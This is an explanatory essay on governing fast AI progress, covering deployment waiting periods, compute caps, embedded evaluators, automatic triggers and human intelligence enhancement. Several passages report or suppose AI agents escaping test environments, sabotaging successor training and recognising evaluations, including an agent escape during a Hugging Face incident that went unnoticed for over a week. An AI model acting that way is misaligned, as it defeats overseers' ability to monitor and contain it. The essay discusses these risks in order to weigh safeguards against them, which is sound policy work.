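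This answers the question about time better for alignment researchers than for institutions. A parliament doesn't need a deceptive model to set up an inspectorate, hire technical staff or require companies to report accidents, and it could have begun all three in 2023. Amodei says slowing would give the public more time to deliberate, but he treats this as an additional benefit. However, Collingridge's dilemma supports him, because legislators who wrote detailed rules during a pause in 2023 would have been thinking about chatbots and would probably have missed the danger of agents that escape from tests.

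### Waiting periods

A waiting period interrupts the loop in which each new model speeds up work on the next. A company may finish a model, test it and use it for safety research, but for a fixed time it must do its capability research with older models. Amodei would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days and let a government agency lengthen it. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, suggested a much longer wait of about nine months in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

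A company could start tomorrow, since it only needs to keep a new model away from some of its own staff and programs. But deciding which models count is difficult. Amodei's version covers a model with "significantly greater capabilities" than earlier ones, so a company that improved its models in many small steps might never trigger it.

### Caps on computing power

Laboratories need computing power to run experiments and train models, so a government could instead limit how much of it they use to make AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) illustrates this with a company that devotes 64% of its computing power to research on making AI more capable, 19% to serving customers and 4% to other research, such as safety. After a shift to slower development, capability research gets 19%, customers 51% and other research 11%. The company keeps all its chips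 and sells more computing time on them.

Capability research is hard to distinguish from other AI research. A method for making a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. Larsen and Dean would count anything that improves capabilities at all as capability research, and they admit that the boundary is difficult to define. To get around this problem, Lifland and colleagues suggested that companies use at least 70% of their computing power for serving customers and at least 25% for safety work whose code and results they publish, with few exceptions. That leaves at most 5% for everything else. A company would hesitate to disguise capability research as safety research if its rivals could read the results.

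Under Larsen and Dean's scheme, a company logs every job that runs on its chips, sorts the jobs by purpose and publishes the totals, and an independent auditor checks them. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that waiting periods need the same audits. Otherwise a company could obey a waiting period on the chips its auditors know about and break it on others.

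*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates caps on research compute as roughly equal to or slightly better than waiting periods before deployment. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period slows it more as AI does more of the research. The waiting period also delays the point at which a new model could sabotage the training of its successor. The post therefore recommends using both, if politics allows.

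### Approval based on evidence of safety

Waits and caps treat every model alike, however dangerous. Amodei also wants the law to block the training or use of models above certain capability levels unless safety and security have improved to match. In the usual version of this idea, a company must argue convincingly that its model won't cause serious harm or escape control, and must stop if outside auditors reject the argument. American law has treated new medicines similarly since 1938.

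Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody yet knows what convincing evidence of safety would look like for a model capable enough to be dangerous. A reviewer of medicines can ask for trials with a known design, while an AI auditor would have to rely on judgement, under pressure from a company with billions of dollars at stake. Westover expects auditors in such a system to approve dangerous models. He also compares safety-case-based pacing to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks.

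Lifland and colleagues still regard a limit on risk as the best rule in principle, if regulators could measure risk well. Their example is 1% existential risk per month. Even that would be loose over time, because a company that ran a 1% risk every month would have about an 11% chance (1 − 0.99¹²) of causing a catastrophe within a year.

### Agreements with other countries

A national law binds only the companies in that country, so most supporters of a long slowdown also want a treaty. Amodei would start with democracies and then seek agreement with China while keeping limits on its access to advanced chips. *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, from the Toda Peace Institute, argues that this approach leaves out too many countries. It calls for the UN General Assembly to begin work on verification before the next major leap in capability, and to draw on arms control methods developed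 by rivals that did not trust each other.

Arms control is only a partial guide to verifying an AI slowdown. During the Cold War, American and Soviet satellites could count missile silos from orbit. A satellite can find a large data centre, but it can't show whether the chips inside are running existing models for customers or training a new one. Telling the difference requires access to the operator's records or equipment attached to the chips, and either could expose commercial and military secrets. A complete halt to training would be easier to verify than a partial slowdown, because inspectors could check that chips were switched off or used only to serve customers.

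### How much time the measures would buy

The AI Futures Project has a mathematical model of how AI research accelerates as AI does more of it. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the model to estimate how much Amodei's proposals would delay the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Estimated delay | What an institution can do in a similar time |
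|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities | Less than one outside test of a model |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks for AI research, 4 weeks for white-collar work | One outside test of a model, which takes METR at least one to two weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period | About 2 months for AI research, 3.5–5 months for white-collar work | Public comment on one American regulation, usually about 60 days |
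| 15% cap on computing power for capability research | About a year until an intelligence explosion | One emergency law, such as the American drug law of 1938 (8 months) |

The first three rows give Lifland's medians, and the last gives Larsen and Dean's rough estimate for a cap that starts in January 2027. Each median comes from a wide range of possible outcomes. Lifland also assumed that the 60–90-day rule would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. A real law would probably start later and cover less. The 14-day estimate assumes that the rule stays in force throughout the acceleration, but Anthropic has so far adopted it only for itself, as an experiment.

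Postponing one training run hardly changes the date because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates that delay. Waiting periods lose some of their effect for a similar reason. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same forecasting model to estimate when AI would far surpass people. In the forecast, a 60-day wait delayed that point by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They explain that researchers keep working with the best older AI model, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

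Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the company's 14-day offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He assumed, optimistically, that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and extreme capabilities. Stopping completely for 14 days at each generation would add 12 weeks in total, but Anthropic wouldn't stop during those periods, so the real delay would be shorter.

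The starting date is far less certain than the size of any delay. The AI Futures Project's median forecast for the automation of nearly all white-collar work is July 2027, while a variant of its model gives February 2029. Most of the difference comes from the variant's assumption, described in *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), that AI gets better only slowly at judging whether an improvement on tests will matter in real use. With the original, faster rate, the variant gives June 2027. One assumption that nobody can yet check therefore moves the date by 20 months, at least four times as much as a 60–90-day wait would.

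If the July 2027 forecast were right, such a wait would delay the milestone to late 2027. The EU's delayed rules on hiring software, due to apply that December, would then take effect at about the time AI could do most of the jobs concerned.

The 14-day wait would be more useful for testing than for legislation. It gives outsiders just enough time to examine a model before the company uses it to build another. A longer wait might delay the full automation of AI research by two months, enough for little more than the comment period on one American regulation. Agencies can shorten that period but may then face a legal challenge, as Layne (2025) discusses in *How Long Is Long Enough?*, a study prompted by the Securities and Exchange Commission's short deadlines for many major rules. The EU's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force.

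To match a slow legislature, a slowdown would have to last for years and change the rate of progress itself. Suppose a law takes L months and can tolerate G-fold growth in time horizons before it is out of date. Horizons must then double no faster than once every

L / log₂ G

months. For a law that takes 36 months and can tolerate tenfold growth, that is 10.8 months, three times the latest doubling time of 3.6 months. It is also slower than the average of about seven months between 2019 and 2025, when legislatures were already struggling to keep up.

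### Whether to pause first

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first or people to lose its benefits, and he believes that careful companies can make the risks very small. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China proved determined to race regardless, under his plan American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, and the United States would try to slow China down. He supports most of Amodei's proposed law, including the power to block a dangerous model. But he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and the American lead over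 China is much shorter than that.

Advocates of slowing AI disagree mainly about how long it would take to learn to control a system far more capable than people. If one or two years are enough, a domestic slowdown with some help from abroad might provide most of that time. If it takes ten, only an international agreement could do so, and starting early matters more because treaties take a long time to negotiate. There is little evidence for either estimate because no one has yet worked out how to control such systems.

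They also differ about what would persuade China. Westover argues that a promise to stop later is hard to believe, whereas a company or country that gives up some progress now shows that it is serious. But a rival might take the advantage without slowing down itself. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks it would be a blunder to halt progress and then have to resume from a worse position. He prefers to adjust the speed to what security and institutions can handle, but complains that nobody has settled what pacing means. Supporters can therefore claim benefits that no actual rule would deliver, and opponents can attack proposals that nobody has made.

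Anthropic's position is awkward because Amodei hopes that good practices at a leading company will spread to its rivals, but acknowledges that staying ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade-off because he considers even the best company's precautions woefully inadequate. He agrees with Amodei that a federal law should set minimum requirements and leave states free to demand more.

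### Whether rivals would catch up

The most common objection is that China would overtake a country that slowed down. If Chinese companies are only six to 12 months behind, the one-year delay that Larsen and Dean estimate could use up the whole lead.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the more important American advantage is in computing power, which he puts at about nine to one. Even with models no better than China's, the United States could run roughly nine times as many, including to defend its own computers. He also doubts that developing AI at full speed is faster. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release.

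His figures allow a rough test of the 15% cap. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, but does research only about 1.9 times as fast, because more chips don't speed up every step. Since 1.9 is close to the square root of 3.5, research speed seems to grow roughly as the square root of computing power. Suppose both laboratories now spend 64% of their computing power on capability research, as in Larsen and Dean's illustration, and the American one cuts its share to 15%:

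relative research speed = √(3.5 × 0.15 / 0.64) ≈ 0.9

The American laboratory would then work at about 90% of the Chinese one's speed and lose a little over a month of its lead in a year. On these numbers, it could slow its research for a year without losing its lead. This estimate assumes that the square-root rule holds, that China's share of spending stays the same and that export controls keep working. If China pooled the chips of several companies in one laboratory, it could catch up much sooner.

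Chinese companies also learn from American models by training on their outputs and, American officials fear, sometimes by stealing methods. Lifland and colleagues argue that slower American progress would slow China too, since there would be less to copy. Parrack adds that a lead offers little protection if a spy can copy the model overnight, and that American laboratories need time to improve their security. Both arguments are reasonable, but they partly conflict. Better security would preserve the American lead, but it would also make China less dependent on American progress, so an American slowdown would affect China less.

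### What a delay would cost

Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, even a one-year delay could result in millions of deaths. The forum post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) warns that a pause could become permanent, because AI progress depends on enormous investment and investors who lost confidence might not come back for decades.

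But slowing the development of new models doesn't have to slow the use of existing ones. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, the share of computing power available to customers rises from 19% to 51%, so hospitals and drug companies could use current models more cheaply. And a better model wouldn't shorten clinical trials. These replies work well for a slowdown of months, but less well for a pause of many years, which would eventually hold back cures that only better models could find.

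So far, little evidence supports the fear about investors. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay and the waiting period. But one day's trading after a six-week postponement is weak evidence of how investors would react if a government stopped the industry's main line of research.

### Whether institutions would use the time

Time alone doesn't produce an inspectorate or a good law. Congress left its ineffective steamboat act of 1838 in place for 14 years. American agencies missed more than half of the deadlines Congress set for them between 1995 and 2014, often by years. If AI slowed down and institutions responded by starting later, they would be as far behind as before.

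Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, lists three things that safe development needs: restraint, progress in making AI safe, and the ability to judge how dangerous a new system would be. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. His list suggests why time can be necessary but not enough, since a regulator that can't measure risk doesn't know when to end the restraint.

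Supporters of slowing mostly accept this. Larsen and Dean say a one-year delay would probably not be enough to prevent disaster, and that governments should spend it building a more lasting system. They also expect the work of slowing AI to improve institutions directly. Auditors who check a company's computing records in 2027 would understand its operations by the time a law depended on their work, much as the FDA's experience with the weak 1906 act helped it enforce the 1938 one.

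A slowdown can also end when a condition is met rather than on a set date. Anthropic says it will extend its training delay beyond January if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. That gives its staff a reason to finish the work, but the company itself decides whether the work is finished.

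## The case for making institutions faster

A slowdown of a year or two would still leave many legislatures behind, so some researchers want governments to work faster as well. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper written for the research nonprofit Forethought, argues that much of this work has to begin before AI starts to transform science.

### A century of change in a decade

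When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would make AI's research effort grow about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows about 4%. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years once AI contributes as much research as people do. Genewein and colleagues estimate more cautiously that running costs fall fourfold a year, which would still make AI's research effort grow tenfold a year.

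To show what this would mean for decision-makers, the paper compresses the years from 1925 to 2025 into a decade. In this version, an atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the actual negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". MacAskill and Moorhouse also compare the situation to one in which technology advances at its usual pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

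The Cuban missile crisis is an imperfect example, because Soviet ships would not have crossed the Atlantic ten times faster. Faster research would more often shorten the time between crises than the crises themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that research would speed up unevenly, with mathematics and computer science moving much faster than drug development.

### Preparations that cannot wait

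MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some of these problems can wait for the very capable AI advisers that the same progress would produce, but they give four reasons why others can't. Some problems will arrive before the advisers do. Some opportunities close early, such as the chance to agree on sharing power before anyone knows who will have it. Early decisions set precedents, and some measures take a long time.

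They would therefore start now on spreading data centres and chip production across several democracies, removing rules that make it needlessly hard for officials to use AI, and drafting law for new subjects such as property in space. The cryptographic weaknesses found in 2026 support the case for starting early, since the replacement standards had taken eight years to prepare.

Preparation can also be wasted on the wrong problem, as Collingridge warned. That is a good reason to start with measures that would help in many situations, such as hiring technical staff and giving agencies emergency powers, and to leave detailed rules on space property until later.

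### AI tools for forecasting, negotiation and public reasoning

MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to build and test AI tools before a crisis, so that officials already know which ones to trust. Forecasting systems could earn that trust through a public record of correct predictions. Fact-checking systems could add context to misleading posts within minutes. Some evidence suggests that AI can change minds for the better. In one experiment the paper cites, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted for a couple of months. But the same skill would help someone spread a false belief, and people who know this may stop listening to any AI.

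A more unusual proposal is to have AI delegates negotiate for governments. Two governments often miss a deal that both would accept because neither will reveal the worst terms it would agree to. Each could disclose those terms to its delegate. The delegates would bargain, report only the agreed deal and erase everything else. Both governments would have to trust that the software really erases the rest, so rivals would need a way to inspect each other's systems before negotiating this way.

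Forecasting has the best evidence so far. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines and had never been won by an AI, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasters on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

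A regulator could use such a system to ask hundreds of questions about a draft rule in an afternoon. However, contests use questions that somebody can settle within months, while a minister usually wants to know what difference a law would make. Parliament either passes the law or doesn't, so nobody sees the other outcome, and it is hard to build a record on such questions.

Results from inside governments are mixed. In late 2024 Britain's Government Digital Service gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's AI assistant for three months, and they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated the same product more closely and found that staff wrote summaries and emails faster but analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less well. It found no good evidence that the department had become more productive. These trials are poor evidence about today's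 models, which are far more capable. But saving minutes on emails doesn't shorten a procedure when most of the delay is waiting for the next meeting. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) reviews research which found that governments, like the early electrified factories, benefit only when they reorganise the work.

Gains are larger when AI takes over a whole step. A British government team built a tool called Consult, which sorts responses to public consultations into themes. It sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results.

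### Rules that take effect automatically

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture briefly sold for one cent. The exchanges had a rule that stopped all trading after a 10% fall in the main index, but the index fell only about 9%.

The Securities and Exchange Commission approved a rule on 10 June, 35 days later. If the price of a large company's shares moved by 10% within five minutes, trading in them stopped for five minutes. The commission had decided in advance what to measure, how large a change would stop trading and when trading would resume, so nobody had to meet to decide these things during a crash.

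Xavier proposes similar "if-then" triggers for AI in public bodies. If a system shows a certain capability, or incidents follow a certain pattern, this immediately triggers tighter access, an independent review or a suspension. Xavier has not tested this framework.

A share price is public and changes by the second, so computers can check it against a limit. AI capability is much harder to use as a trigger, because tests are slow and models often recognise when they are being tested. An event would be an easier trigger. For example, an AI agent that reaches a computer outside its test environment could automatically lose its internet connection until a person has reviewed what happened. This might have cut short the attack on Hugging Face, but only if monitoring had detected the escape, which OpenAI's staff missed for more than a week.

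Automatic rules can also make things worse. On 24 August 2015, a later version of the trading rules caused nearly 1,300 trading halts. Many were in funds that hold a basket of shares, and traders struggled to value the funds while some of those shares weren't trading. The exchanges then revised the rules. A badly chosen trigger for AI could shut down a hospital's systems when doctors most needed them.

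### Rules that expire

The 2010 trading halts began as a six-month trial, which let the commission act before it knew whether they would work. It extended the trial several times and replaced the halts with a better system in 2013. Lawmakers can do the same with a sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date unless they renew it.

Xavier suggests reviewing AI rules every three or six months. With six-month reviews, AI time horizons grow only about threefold between reviews at the most recent doubling time, so the people who write the first version don't have to predict far ahead.

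Britain's Coronavirus Act of March 2020 combined both methods. Most of its emergency powers were due to end after two years, and the House of Commons voted every six months on whether to keep them. Ministers gave up some powers early, and most of the rest ended on schedule.

But an expiry date also helps anyone who wants no rule at all, since they only have to prevent a vote. In July 2023 one American senator blocked the renewal of a programme that inspected chemical plants' defences against terrorists. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but the programme lapsed and inspections stopped. Lawmakers could avoid this by making a company's permission expire instead of the rule. Delay would then hurt the company, giving it a reason to want the review finished on time.

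### Private regulators that compete

Governments can rarely pay AI experts what companies pay them. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), by Jack Clark and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, proposes drawing private money and talent into regulation. Clark was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic.

Their worked example is commercial drones, whose AI an attacker can fool with misleading inputs. The government first sets the result it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents from these attacks. It then licenses private regulators, either companies or nonprofits, and requires every drone company to hire one. The private regulators choose their own methods and compete for customers by finding cheaper or better ones. The government checks whether they achieve the result and can act against those that don't. In self-regulation, by contrast, the industry decides what counts as safe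 enough.

Private regulators could speed up regulation because they can change their tests without waiting for a new law. The weakness is that companies choose and pay the people who check them. Boat owners paid the steamboat inspectors of 1838, who achieved little. Clark and Hadfield themselves examine two modern failures. Banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their investments, and the agencies gave top ratings to many investments that collapsed in 2008. American regulators let Boeing employees do much of the safety work on the 737 MAX, two of which crashed and killed 346 people.

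They find more hope in Britain's regulators of lawyers and in private firms that certify medical devices. But device certification has failed too. A German certifier repeatedly approved the quality controls of PIP, a French company that was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone.

A government could reduce the conflict of interest by assigning a regulator to each company and paying the regulators from a common fund, but that would remove much of the competition between them. The government would also still have to measure how well each regulator prevents harm. Drones crash often enough for it to compare private regulators by their records, but a careful regulator and a careless one would have the same record on a catastrophe that has never happened.

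### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside testers have usually received a finished AI model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The alternative is to have outside evaluators work inside the company. Amodei committed Anthropic to this in September 2026, comparing the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access".

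Both men said evaluators should be free to publish their findings. But in the negotiations that followed, both companies sought significant control over publication to protect their trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). One person who had dealt with the companies told Reuters that judging a risk often requires information a company considers a trade secret.

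The companies then agreed to different terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff had started to receive access much like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that they have company equipment and desks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe each group's terms in detail.

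| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who and how long | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal tools, nearly as Anthropic's own risk assessors use them | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models, at least one of them unreleased, and selected safety tests |
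| Who publishes | METR, and Anthropic can't veto its reports | Apollo, in two reports | Transluce, but nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the company can withhold | Certain sensitive information | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion | Trade secrets and other non-public information |

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may say so if OpenAI refuses. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls well short of Altman's promise.

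Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, made a similar complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages, and she thought only two of the groups could talk to employees, who help outsiders find what they missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. But OpenAI's safety committee will receive Transluce's full report, so the withheld findings will at least reach people who can act on them.

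METR's report on how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic is an early test of what the public will learn. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could tell readers what kinds of evidence were missing, so they know how much they have to take on trust.

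Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that an accountant checks a company's figures against settled rules, but AI companies don't make standard safety claims that an outsider could prove or disprove. Cotra argues that standards for these claims can't develop while the evidence stays private, because other researchers can't examine how the evaluators reached their judgement.

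The comparison with banks also fails because METR has less authority than bank examiners. SE Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can take back any power METR has over it, and that some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. An American bank can't dismiss its examiners or hide its records from them, and their agency can order it to change. Even those powers don't always prevent failures. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed in March 2023.

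Voluntary access began about a month after Amodei promised it, whereas a law might have taken years. Legislators could now use that experience to write a legal right of access that no company could withdraw.

### Whether people can still consent

The main objection to faster institutions is that much of the delay has a purpose. A consultation gives people time to find out that a rule affects them and to object. A court gives the accused time to study the evidence and answer it. An election campaign gives voters time to hear the other side. If an institution makes decisions faster than people can understand them, people may no longer govern it, even though they are still subject to it. Trying to keep up with AI would then have caused a form of the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

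This happened in Australia even with simple software. From 2015 the government used a program, later known as Robodebt, to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. It compared their reported income with an average based on yearly tax data, which gave wrong results for anyone whose earnings varied. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week. People had to prove that they did not owe the money, and officials had not made this any easier. The government claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people before it accepted that the method was unlawful.

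Institutions are also easiest to speed up where the fewest people have to agree. The United Arab Emirates, whose rulers don't need the approval of an elected parliament, said in 2025 that it would use AI to help write its laws and expected this to make lawmaking up to 70% faster.

Defenders of faster institutions can reply that getting consent is only part of the time it takes to make a law. Suppose a law takes 24 months of research, analysis and drafting, and 12 months of consultation, debate and voting. If AI cut only the first part, to three months, the law would take 15 months instead of 36. At the latest doubling time, AI time horizons would grow about 18-fold before the law took effect, instead of a thousandfold. Even if the first part took no time, they would grow tenfold. The time people need to consent therefore limits how fast laws can be made, but most legislatures are far from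 that limit.

People can also consent to a rule once instead of approving each use of it. Investors didn't vote on the trading halts of August 2015, but regulators had consulted on the rule and could change it afterwards. This works for actions that are easy to reverse, such as a five-minute halt or a suspended internet connection, but much less well for taking away someone's income.

The two kinds of task overlap somewhat, however. Whoever sorts 50,000 responses into themes influences which complaints a minister hears about, and whoever writes the first draft decides what everyone else will argue over. Officials should therefore publish the responses along with the summary, so that people can check whether the summary left out their views.

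AI also creates more of the work that it helps institutions do faster. American regulators received about 22 million comments on their 2017 plan to drop rules on equal treatment of internet traffic, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Many of the fakes were crude copies of one another, but AI can now write millions of different comments. An agency that uses AI to sort them still won't know how many people sent them.

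## The case for raising human intelligence by biological means

Even with faster procedures, the same people would still write the rules and check the AI systems. Some researchers would rather make people more intelligent, through drugs, embryo selection or gene editing. They hope that more intelligent people could solve AI alignment and would also govern better.

### What cleverer people would be for

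Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former AI safety researcher, makes the boldest case in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. He thinks that surviving artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at any intellectual task, will probably require solving philosophical problems that nobody alive can solve in the few decades he expects to have. He therefore wants to create many people whose cognitive ability is seven standard deviations above average, which corresponds to an IQ of 205. About one person in a trillion would reach that level by chance, and only about 100 billion people have ever lived.

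No test can measure an IQ of 205, because test makers set their scales by testing existing people. Supporters still aim that high because, according to *FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification*, the hard part is finding good reason to believe that a method raises general intelligence at all, and researchers who had such a method could probably strengthen it.

Supporters disagree about what should happen to AI in the meantime. Some see enhancement as a way to help build AI safely. *New Paper*, a note from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called one form of embryo selection strategically significant for developing friendly AI. Yudkowsky, who founded the institute, now wants governments to halt the development of more capable AI worldwide, and he considers raising human intelligence the most promising use of the time. Benson-Tilsen, whose view lies between these,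 thinks that there is probably enough time, and that delaying AI helps only if people have some way out of the problem.

Cleverer people might also build dangerous AI sooner. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, tsvibt (2025) expects enhancement to lower the risk of extinction from AI, but invites others to prove him wrong. The danger is smaller under Yudkowsky's plan, because a halt would also apply to enhanced people. Without a halt, the best-paid job open to a young genius might well be at an AI company.

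The claim about government is weaker. Intelligence helps most when people want the same thing but don't know how to get it, as when Congress wanted fewer boiler explosions but nobody could agree on why boilers exploded. It helps less when interests conflict. The makers of leaded petrol were already smart enough to see an alternative, and raising intelligence would also make lobbyists more effective.

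### Drugs and brain stimulation

Stimulants work within hours. Doctors prescribe methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) and amphetamines for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and modafinil for narcolepsy, but some healthy students and employees take them to get more done.

Analyses that pool many trials find small benefits at most. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* cites one by Repantis and colleagues, in which methylphenidate had some effect on memory but didn't significantly improve attention or executive function (the ability to plan and control one's actions). A later analysis by Carl Roberts and colleagues, from 2020, put the average effect on cognition at 0.21 standard deviations for methylphenidate and 0.12 for modafinil, and found no effect for amphetamine. An effect of 0.21 standard deviations would be about three points on an IQ scale, but these trials tested particular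 skills rather than IQ, and the benefit ends when the drug wears off.

Tests of memory and attention are also simpler than most work. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave 40 healthy volunteers a harder puzzle. The volunteers had to find the most valuable set of items that a knapsack could hold, given each item's weight and value. Each volunteer came four times, at least a week apart, and each time took a single dose of methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo without knowing which.

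The volunteers found the best answer about half the time, and the drugs made no significant difference to that. But on the drugs they worked harder:

| Drug | Extra time per attempt | Extra moves per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate | 29 seconds | 6.1 |
| Dextroamphetamine | 19 seconds | 7.2 |
| Modafinil | 9 seconds (not significant) | 1.9 (not significant) |

The extra effort was of lower quality. With all three drugs, each move added less value to the knapsack. The average drop was as large as if the puzzle had become 1.5 points harder on a scale from 0 to 4. People who were above average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, and vice versa (the correlation for methylphenidate was −0.43). Bowman and colleagues found that volunteers on the drugs filled the knapsack more randomly at the start and then moved more items in and out. A trial of single doses and one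 kind of puzzle can't establish how regular use affects work, but packing a knapsack is closer than remembering a list of words to a task such as planning a year of inspections.

Brain stimulation has a similar problem. In the most common method, a device passes a weak current through electrodes on the scalp. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes a 2013 experiment by Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh in which stimulating one brain area helped people learn numerical material but made their use of it less automatic. Stimulating another area had the opposite effect. In 2015 Jared Horvath and colleagues pooled studies of single sessions and found no reliable effect on cognition in healthy people, although other researchers criticised how they combined the results.

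Benson-Tilsen dismisses most quick methods, including drugs, as "weaksauce". He thinks stimulation might help people do their best thinking more often, but probably wouldn't make their best thinking any better.

### Choosing among embryos

Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos to choose from, and a laboratory can read each embryo's DNA from a few cells. To predict intelligence, researchers compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their test results and estimate how strongly each genetic variant is associated with a higher result. An embryo's polygenic score is a count of these variants, each weighted by its estimated effect.

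The expected advantage of the top-scoring embryo over an average one from the same parents is approximately

gain = i(n) × 15 × √(R²/2)

where R² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score predicts, and i(n) is how far the best of n embryos is expected to lie above their average, in standard deviations. It is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. The formula halves R² because the scores of siblings vary only about half as much as those of unrelated people. With ten embryos and an R² of 0.05, the gain is 1.54 × 15 × √0.025, or about 3.7 IQ points. With five, a typical number for one round of IVF, it is 2.8.

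Shulman and Bostrom (2014) made a much higher early estimate in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, a gain of about 11.5 points from choosing the best of ten embryos. The formula gives that gain only with an R² of 0.5, far higher than any score has reached. They were asking what selection might eventually achieve, and even so they expected its effects over 50 years to be significant but probably not drastic.

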